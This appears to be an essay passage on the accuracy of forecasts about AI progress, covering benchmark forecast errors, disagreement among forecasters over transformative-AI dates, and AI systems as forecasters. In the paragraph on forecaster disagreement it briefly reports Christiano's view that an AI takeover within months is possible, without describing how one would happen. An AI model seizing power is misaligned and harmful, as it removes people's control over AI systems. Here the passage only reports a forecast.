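Errors in forecasting AI test scores have not grown over these years, as they should have if prediction becomes harder when machines approach human ability. In Steinhardt's first contest, forecasts a year ahead missed by about 38 and 10 percentage points. In the 2025 survey, the four forecasts given as percentages missed by about 1, 7, 13 and 20 points. This is evidence against a steady decline in foresight, but it doesn't prove that foresight improved, because the tests and the forecasters were different and the second group was unusually inclined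 to expect fast progress.

Forecasts of the pace of AI research may be an exception. If METR's central estimate is right, a team that studies this question full-time was badly wrong about a date less than three months away. One miss can't establish a trend, but a feedback loop would make the pace of research especially hard to forecast, because a small error in estimating the loop's strength would grow with each round.

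Forecasters disagree widely. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI systems better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for a less demanding milestone, although they answered before METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi thought full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. He also reported that Christiano, who had once given AI little chance of an olympiad gold, now considered an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months possible.

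It is harder to judge whether disagreement has grown. In 2018, Kurzweil's guess of 2029 and Brooks's of 2200 were already 171 years apart, but that dispute hardly affected what anyone needed to do at the time. Today's best-known forecasts are closer together, but governments have less time to find out which is right, and whether the date is 2027 or 2050 affects what they need to do now.

AI systems may soon make some of these forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says that AI systems have come close to the accuracy of the best human forecasters and are improving rapidly. If they stop at about that level, the best human forecasters are probably already near the limit of how well anyone can predict world events. If they become far more accurate, much of the past error came from the forecasters, and people with access to such systems could predict further ahead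 than any human expert does today.

We can't judge from past forecasts how well people can predict what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives, because every forecast with a known outcome concerns a world without it. If Vinge's opaque wall exists, forecasts could remain as good as ever until people reach it. Nor can we tell from a good record whom to believe about the more distant future. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risks of the coming century.
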